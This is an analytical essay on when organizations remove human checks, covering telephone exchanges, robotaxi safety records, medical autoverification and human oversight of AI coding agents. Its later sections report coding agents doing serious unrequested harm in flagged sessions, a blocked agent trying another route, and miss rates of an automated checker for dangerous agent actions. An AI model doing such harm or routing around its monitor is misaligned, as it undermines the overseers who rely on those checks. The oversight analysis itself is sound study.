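In New York, the dispute is about conductors, who ride in addition to the driver. Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn’t Special* (2025) calls the city nearly unique in having both. Most other metros run without conductors, so doubts about reliability probably don't explain why New York keeps them. The state legislature voted almost unanimously to ban one-person trains, and in November 2025 the governor had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways* quotes an estimate that one-person crews could save over $440 million a year. As with the flight engineer on the 737, bargaining and politics seem to matter more here than the machinery.

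### The automatic telephone exchange

Operators at manual telephone exchanges connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to study why AT&T didn't install its first dial exchange until 1919 or its last until 1978.

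Reliability partly explains the first delay. In pilot tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment gave no better service than operators and no real savings. It matched operators on speed and error rates only around 1917, when AT&T began recommending it for large cities. But some independent companies had already installed Strowger's switches, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. Those areas might otherwise have had no service at night, so even a less reliable machine might have been an improvement.

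AT&T had also built the rest of its business around operators handling each call. Callers gave an exchange name and a four-digit number, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T assigned letters to the digits. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Replacing them required new telephones and directories, other ways to do these jobs and regulators' approval for any price changes. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented it.

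Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such links can keep a firm from adopting a machine that does one task more cheaply than a person. In the model, each activity, such as billing, combines its own task with a task common to all activities, such as connecting calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activity costs $85 when people do both tasks, that automating either task saves $10, and that splitting the tasks between a person and a machine adds $15. Automating only the common task raises the cost to $90, so the firm wouldn't do it even if the machine were free. Automating both lowers the cost to $65, which may justify buying the equipment.

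After 1919, city size mattered most in the spread of dial service. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, which is over a billion for 45,000 subscribers. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, a town with a tenth as many subscribers saves only about a hundredth as much by automating. The last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 residents.

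The machines presumably made no more errors in small towns than in large cities, so the large cities' lower break-even point is a better explanation than reliability for why they automated first. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that AT&T automated sooner where young women, its main source of operators, were harder to hire. AT&T's monopoly could have weakened its incentive to cut costs, but regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, closed their last manual exchanges 64 and 79 years after opening their first automatic ones.

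Automation didn't remove all the telephone operators either. In cities of up to 100,000 people, their number fell by nearly half after the switch to dial. Those who stayed were older on average, probably because the remaining work, such as long-distance calls and emergencies, was harder. The telephone companies also employed more clerks and mechanics.

### Reliability as one condition among several

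AT&T's history is good evidence that a large company may wait until a machine matches its workers before it removes them. Metro regulators require something similar. But meeting this condition didn't determine when organizations removed people. AT&T opened its first dial exchange about two years after the machines matched operators and its last about 60 years after, and the Docklands trains still carry attendants. Predicting when an organization will remove people also requires knowing the size of the operation, the cost of changing everything around the task and who can block the change.

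The wait may be shorter for AI. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish tasks that a machine can take over in isolation from tasks linked to many others, and mention fraud detection as a case where AI has spread relatively quickly. An AI agent can often read the same documents and use the same software as the person it replaces, so an insurer may not need the equivalent of new telephones and directories. If so, organizations could remove people much sooner after the system becomes reliable enough, or even before, which would leave less time to find out what else those people had been doing.

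## Driverless cars and automated medical tests

Driverless cars use existing streets, so a company can remove the driver without rebuilding streets the way metros rebuild their stations. It still has to decide whether the car drives well enough alone, and Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published how it makes that decision. Clinical laboratories and the makers of some medical tests also follow written criteria.

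### How Waymo decides

Waymo began testing in 2009 with trained people at the wheel. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), its system made the world's first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, dates the first driverless service for the public to 2020, in Phoenix. The 2015 trip showed that the system could drive alone at least once, but not that it could do so reliably. Five more years passed before the public could ride without a driver. One would expect such a gap if reliability set the pace, though Waymo may also have needed the time to build a business and satisfy regulators.

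A driverless car has nobody to take over if a part fails. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that Waymo therefore specified redundant brakes and steering, and a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop. It also acknowledges that the question "How safe is safe enough?" had no widely accepted answer.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge whether its driverless cars are safe enough. Some compare the car with human drivers. Engineers predict how often a new version of the software will crash per million miles, at each level of severity, and compare the prediction with a human benchmark. They also simulate dangerous situations caused by other road users and check whether the car avoids crashes as well as a model of a sober, attentive driver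 does. Other criteria set fixed targets, such as how often a car may get stranded or break a traffic rule. Several concern the engineers' work, such as whether they have finished analysing hazards and dealt with known bugs.

Waymo did not publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. Inside Waymo, specialists propose the targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a Safety Board approves the targets and each release. Setting targets before each evaluation stops the company from lowering them after it sees the results.

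The twelve results are not combined into a score, and no criterion automatically overrides the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. The board also decides how to deploy a release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually and cap the fleet's mileage in each city. A cap limits the damage if the system crashes more often than its engineers predicted. At the same crash rate, a fleet capped at one million miles has a tenth of the crashes it would have over ten million.

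Waymo removes people in stages. A specialist first sits behind the wheel, then the cars carry employees with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally they carry the public. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start employee-only rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. In Dallas, it admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone in August. Meanwhile, it was testing a new vehicle model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, although the same generation of software already drove other vehicles without one.

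When a situation is unusual or unclear, the cars' software can also ask a remote human agent for more information about the surroundings. Waymo says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune that because of such support the cars are highly automated but not autonomous, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Remote help has the same weakness as a claims desk that sends only flagged cases to people, because nothing triggers a request when the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

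### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
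| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 3, 183 and 80) and treat the human benchmark as exact. They reflect only random variation in those counts, while critics mostly object to the benchmark.

People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

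Robotaxis also drive empty between customers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars currently drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. This could lower the number of injury crashes, since an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty seats can't explain a fall in violent collisions.

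Choosing which human drivers to compare with Waymo's cars is a harder problem. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober. Waymo notes that there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The crash rate of people doing the same work is therefore unknown, and Waymo's advantage over them could be smaller than 82%.

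Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo accepts that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. It also does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone.

IIHS's own comparison was less favourable to Waymo but still clearly positive. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers over the same distance. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's advantage therefore seems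 much larger in crashes that hurt someone than in minor ones.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. This doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every company that files federal reports, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that the largest improvements were at intersections. In Waymo's latest data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end collisions was smaller, from 169 to 88.

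### Sending the specialists back to the freeway

None of these comparisons covers freeways, because Waymo had driven too little on them. It began offering freeway trips to the public in California in November 2025, then suspended them in several cities in May 2026 because its cars handled construction zones badly. A day before the suspension, it had paused all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company then filed a software recall covering nearly 4,000 cars after 13 construction-zone incidents. Freeway trips returned gradually from late July.

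On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets and went back to testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

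Nobody was hurt in the November incidents and no car crashed, so a crash rate would not have shown the problem. The DMV acted because the same recognizable failure kept happening after Waymo had tried to fix it. Three cars making the same mistake at one site also suggests the whole fleet shared the fault. Unlike an insurer that had dismissed all its handlers, Waymo could bring people back quickly because it still employed specialists to test new cities and vehicles.

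The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, however good their average safety record is. Reimer regards human drivers' safety as a reasonable starting point but expects that robotaxis will also have to become "magnitudes safer" on average as they spread.

### Cruise, Tesla and Aurora

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. That month a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe response to a crash, but the software had misclassified this one. Cruise did not make the dragging clear to regulators, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash.

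Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report but had no mileage for the company, so nobody outside Cruise could calculate its crash rate or tell whether it was safer than human drivers on average. Cruise lost the permits because of one severe failure and because regulators doubted that they would hear about others.

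Tesla started its Robotaxi service in Austin with human monitors in the cars. Elon Musk announced their removal in January 2026, but the fleet seems to have run entirely without them only from August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese report that uses data from the tracking site Robotaxi Tracker. The delay could mean that Tesla kept monitors in some cars until it was satisfied with how the cars drove, or equally that Musk announced the removal before the cars were ready.

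*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unmonitored mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over one million by early September. A million miles is very little evidence of safety. On the Austin streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. If Tesla's cars drove a million miles on similar streets without one, the rule of three would establish only that their rate is below three per million, slightly better than the human rate. Showing that they also have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would take nearly 18 million miles without one. Tesla also has data from its monitored cars and from customers who supervise its driving software, but those data show how the software performs with a person ready to step in.

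*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates from federal reports that robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than miles driven. The robotaxis have driven so few miles that a handful of crashes could produce this result, so it is weak evidence that they have become less safe. The low mileage makes it just as hard for Tesla to show that removing the monitors was safe.

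Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025. Favarò and colleagues note that Aurora, like Waymo, had published the structure of its safety case, the documented argument that its system is safe enough. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which pointed to prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the observer would not drive and that its system did not need one. Because the request came from a supplier's caution about its own parts, Aurora's trucks could have met every target for driving and still carried a person.

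### Laboratory results, eye scans and chest X-rays

Clinical laboratories have released some results without human review for more than twenty years, a practice called *autoverification*. After an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, software checks the result against the laboratory's rules. These may require a value between 3.0 and 5.8 units, a change of less than 1.0 since the patient's last test, and no warning from the analyser (these limits are invented). The analyser must also have given correct results for control samples, whose true values the laboratory knows. Results that pass every rule go straight to the doctor, and a technologist examines the rest.

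The rules apply to single results, so the laboratory can use them without knowing its overall error rate. They catch implausible results but miss wrong ones that look plausible. If a nurse swaps the blood tubes of two healthy patients, both results will probably pass, and a technologist who looked at the same two numbers would see nothing wrong either. The laboratory would catch almost none of these errors with or without the technologist's review, so removing that review is easy to justify.

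The first autonomous test for diabetic eye disease had to meet a threshold for the whole system. A camera in a doctor's office photographs the back of the eye, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician reads the image. Before the trial, the developers set targets of 85% for *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, and 82.5% for *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Abràmoff and co-authors reported in 2018 that the system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial with 900 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it that year. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

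The error rate these targets imply depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. The system would miss about 13 of the 100 and wrongly refer about 84 of the other 900. It would tell about 829 people that nothing is wrong, and 13 of them, or 1.6%, would have the disease. If half the people tested had the disease, the same software with the same sensitivity would be wrong in about 12% of the cases where it found nothing.

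The trial compared the system with expert graders who used better images, not with the ordinary doctors whose patients would take the test. The alternative to the test may be no eye examination, just as the alternative to an automatic telephone exchange in a rural area may have been no telephone service. For patients who would otherwise go unexamined, a test that finds 87% of cases is a large improvement.

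Chest X-ray systems automate a much narrower decision. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification in 2022 for software that reports an X-ray without a radiologist only if it finds nothing abnormal, and sends every other image to a person. In 2023, Plesner and colleagues estimated how such a system would handle the X-rays of 1,529 patients in Copenhagen. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images but recognized only 28% of the normal ones, so it could have correctly reported 120 X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, without a radiologist.

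At 99.1% sensitivity, ten of the 130 images that the system would have reported as normal were abnormal. The share is high because 72% of these patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. Only one of the ten was a critical case, and the hospital radiologists' reports had missed far more abnormal images than the system did. In a screening programme for healthy people, the same sensitivity would leave a much smaller share of abnormal images among those reported as normal.

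### What the thresholds have in common

| | Who set the threshold | Relative to people? | How failures come to light | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo, without publishing it | Partly, against average drivers and a model of an attentive one | Crash reports, police, video | Remote help; testing in new cities, vehicles and conditions |
| Laboratory results | Each laboratory | No, fixed rules for each result | Control samples; doctors who doubt a result | Results that break a rule |
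| Eye test | The developers, with the FDA deciding on approval | No, fixed targets against expert graders | Later examinations | Referred patients and unreadable images |
| Chest X-rays | The maker, subject to certification | Not in its release rule, though studies compare it with radiologists | Later scans or symptoms | Every image that may be abnormal |

Outside regulators have more influence over driverless cars than the table suggests. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that both UN and EU rules for automated driving use human performance as their baseline. California has since added readiness criteria for permits and standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A human baseline gives regulators something to measure against, but if humans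 perform poorly, it can justify a machine that does too. Fixed targets avoid this problem, though someone has to choose the number.

Driverless cars and automated medical tests differ most in how visible their failures are. When a Waymo car enters a construction site, other drivers film it, and the company may stop the service within days. When an eye test misses a case, the patient goes home reassured, and the error may surface a year later or never. Developers of medical tests therefore have to establish more about a test's reliability before approval, while a car company can start in a small area and learn from what goes wrong.

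The medical systems also mostly leave the consequential decisions to people. The X-ray software can declare an image normal but can't diagnose a tumour, and the eye test sends a patient to a specialist who decides on treatment. Some insurers similarly pay claims automatically but send refusals to human handlers. Such a system doesn't need to handle the hardest cases, but it has to be reliable on the ones it decides, which may be very few. In Copenhagen, radiologists would still have read more than nine X-rays in ten, and a hospital that wanted to save more of their time would have had to let the software miss more disease.

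## What usage data and surveys show about checking AI agents

Waymo's board decides when a car may drive without a specialist, but people who use AI agents to write software mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch the agents. The agents' makers log those decisions, so for coding there are records of what people do as well as their survey answers.

### What changes as people gain experience

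Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's API, which other firms use to build agents on its models. Claude Code users can approve each action or let every action run without approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

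People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

People can supervise an agent by approving its commands before they run or by interrupting it while it works, so one method can replace the other. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one and have little need to interrupt, but users who let commands run have to step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise and have not necessarily stopped.

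This switch probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and the share of turns with automatic approval also doubled from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns when everything runs automatically and only 1% when they approve each action. A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In that case, the extra interruptions would be weak evidence of how closely people were watching.

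Many interruptions don't correct the agent. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The share of the agent's mistakes they catch is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they let pass.

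On the API, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A firm that wanted to check the work most likely to be wrong would involve people more on complex tasks, but those tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer. Both percentages are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a person.

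### Autonomy that goes unused

Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which its agents can handle more independence than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If the agent's skill had been the limit, turns should have jumped in length with each new model, but they didn't. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the agent more and tried more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

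The steady growth is evidence that peak skill is not the only limit. It is consistent with people waiting until they have seen a system work dependably, but equally consistent with people falling out of the habit of checking because it is dull.

Anthropic's records of its own staff are closer to a test of whether supervision falls as an agent improves. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so a task with a mistake that neither Claude nor the employee noticed would count as a success.

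Anthropic contrasts the longest turns in its usage data with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR counts human working time. A 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent alone, so sensible caution may partly explain why people give agents less autonomy than they could handle.

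### How automatic checking became the default

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts for single actions. They started 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. By June, 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run all or nearly all commands without asking.

An approval rate of 97% could reflect careful review if about 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, which seldom arise with a command that lists the files in a folder. Still, people do object when they have something to judge, so a firm that keeps only one check might do better to keep the one on plans.

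From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions ran in *auto mode* unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second AI model checks any action that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Large organizations at first had to switch auto mode on, which gave their administrators time to review it. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

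Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". Waymo also uses a human baseline, but Anthropic's is lower because it describes people who have got used to clicking. The checker only had to beat reviewers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and the agent didn't need to reach any particular error rate.

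Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its checker at the time missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted at the company, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic called the checker a substantial improvement for people who skip the permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

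The same post gives a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic left out when it reported the experiment with testers. The earlier checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the checker would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block about 400 harmless ones. A person facing 50 false alarms for every real one would probably stop reading them. A blocked agent tries another route, so automated checkers can be much stricter than a system that refers doubtful actions to people.

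Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has built a similar checker. Cursor reports that the checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

Usage data is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would be equally harmful overall. Users also chose the mode themselves at that time, and may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work.

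### Work that people still approve by hand

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Anthropic customers who make similar exceptions. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when the agent touches live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses it for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent message other people without approval. These are satisfied users whom Anthropic chose to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common such exceptions are.

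In each case the agent is presumably about as reliable on the excepted work as elsewhere, but a mistake would do more damage. Suppose reading an approval prompt takes ten seconds, or 28 cents at $100 an hour, and a dangerous command does $5,000 of damage (invented numbers). At the testers' catch rate, a prompt is worth reading if more than about one command in 2,450 is dangerous. In the experiment, a checker that screened the commands first missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, and people stopped only six of those. Reading the prompts as well is then worthwhile only if more than about one command in 100 is dangerous before screening. On a live system, where the damage might be $500,000, the threshold falls to one in 10,000. An engineer could therefore reasonably drop the prompts on ordinary code and keep them on live systems, whatever the agent's reliability.

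### Code that nobody may have read

In auto mode, people no longer approve individual steps, but they may still read the result. Software teams usually propose a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. If nobody reads the pull request either, no human remains in the workflow.

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, that began with an AI agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to over 40% in September, when there were 110 million pull requests in total.

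Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. In the second quarter, contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses this figure to estimate how much faster research at Anthropic has become, though Anthropic warns, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Reviewers still have to get through the extra code, whether or not it is valuable. If an engineer once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code (a hypothetical figure), reading eight times as much at the same speed would fill the working day. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reading faster, leaving some code unread or giving part of the reading to AI.

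InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code team and that nobody keeps a complete picture of how it all works. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which human reviewers could hardly have done. People may still read the code before merging it, but a reviewer without an overall picture is less likely to notice when a change breaks something elsewhere.

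METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. People therefore still seem to be needed for the most consequential decisions, even if AI writes most of the code.

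Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid revealing confidential information to other AI developers.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) uses public records of 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 projects. Reviewsaur sells software that quizzes reviewers on the code they approve, so it benefits if people believe that reviewers don't read the code. The report found that 62% of approvals came without a single word and that a third of pull requests in team projects had no approval. In the same projects, the share of wordless approvals had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022.

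A reviewer can read code carefully and have no comments, so a silent approval is weak evidence that the reviewer didn't read the change. Reviewsaur's strictest measure counts approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the change. There were 509, or about one for every 150 merged pull requests. The true share of unread code could be anywhere between this and the much higher figures for silent approval. The timing of the increase fits the spread of AI, but the typical pull request also grew from 85 to 124 lines, and people read larger changes less closely whether a person or AI wrote them.

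When contributors to volunteer software projects stop checking AI-written code, the maintainers have to do all the checking. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine that Lamb helps maintain. Its backlog rose from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb thinks the senders read little of what they submitted. Much of the code works but solves the wrong problem or hides a fault without fixing its cause, and automatic tests seldom detect that. He knows of no valuable production system that AI agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

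### What firms say in surveys

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how organizations run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had an agent in production or in a pilot. Among those agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of these agents.

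Interviewed teams said they gave up capability to keep control. Most laid out the sequence of steps in advance, and some let the agent only read data or write reports. Others gave the agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less damage. One team was running old models alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows. This is good evidence that reliability limits deployment more than peak skill does, since these teams had more capable systems available and chose to restrict them.

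The 74% figure for human checking comes from only 31 respondents, so the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 86%. Respondents could name several methods, and 52% named checking by another AI model, so not all of the 74% rely mainly on people. Reliability ranked as the top difficulty because 38% chose a category that also included robustness and the ability to handle more users. Interviewees limited the number of steps agents take for reasons besides reliability, including speed.

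Two of the teams had developed a process similar to the routing and sample audits an insurer might use. An AI model scores its confidence in each answer, experts review the low-confidence answers, and people also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

By late 2026, surveys of software firms describe much less human control. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code, and 26% were very confident that they understood such code as well as code written by people. The largest bottleneck, named by 45%, was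 review capacity.

If these answers are accurate, many firms handed review to AI before they trusted the code, because they had run out of reviewers. That supports the explanation that cost decides. But a firm that uses an AI reviewer may still have a person read the code afterwards. CodeRabbit also benefits if customers think human reviewers can't keep up.

An academic survey not tied to a commercial product found more caution. Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they treat pull requests written by AI. Respondents didn't reject these automatically, but they wanted a small, well-explained change, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility after the merge. Most of these conditions apply to the human contributor, so an agent that made fewer mistakes would still fail them if nobody took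 responsibility for its work.

### Where stated reasons and recorded behaviour disagree

Developers say they can fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their tasks, according to Tokenfeed's summary of a 2026 Anthropic report. Yet experienced Claude Code users let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions. Part of the difference is that surveys mostly cover review of the final result, while usage logs mostly record approval of individual steps. A developer can let an agent run freely for an hour, then read the result and truthfully say they review AI's work.

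In 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, though they believed it sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). People who misjudge their own speed may also misjudge how carefully they check AI's work.

METR's attempt to repeat the experiment suffered from selection bias. Developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't join a group that had to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. METR (2026) therefore considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds people up, although it thinks the speed-up has probably increased.

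Selection also affects the usage records. Anthropic's experience data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day and was among the product's most committed users. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always let the agent run freely and 80 always approve each action. If all of the 20 keep using it but only 30 of the 80 do, the share of people who let it run rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic's figures could come partly from this kind of dropout. Following the same people over time would distinguish it from real changes in behaviour.

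Pan and colleagues had a different selection problem. They studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, and found many participants through their professional networks. Their sample leaves out agents that firms abandoned as too unreliable and agents at firms that wouldn't discuss them. The teams that answered may have been unusually careful, so the share of deployed agents with a human check could be lower than 74%.

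Most early users of agents write software, and software work accounted for nearly half of the actions on Anthropic's API. People can run code to see whether it works, and can usually undo a change. In contrast, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to prepare requests for insurance approval, and learns of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. Coders' growing willingness to let agents run is therefore a poor guide to when an insurer could safely do the same.

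## Agencies and firms that removed people while error rates were high

Two government agencies removed people from decisions about benefits, where mistakes are usually much harder to undo than those of an unchecked coding agent. Their systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, are the strongest evidence against the claim that organizations wait for reliability before they remove people. Both systems followed fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to how modern AI fails. But lawsuits and public inquiries revealed internal records that organizations seldom publish, and these show how the agencies decided to remove people.

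### Robodebt

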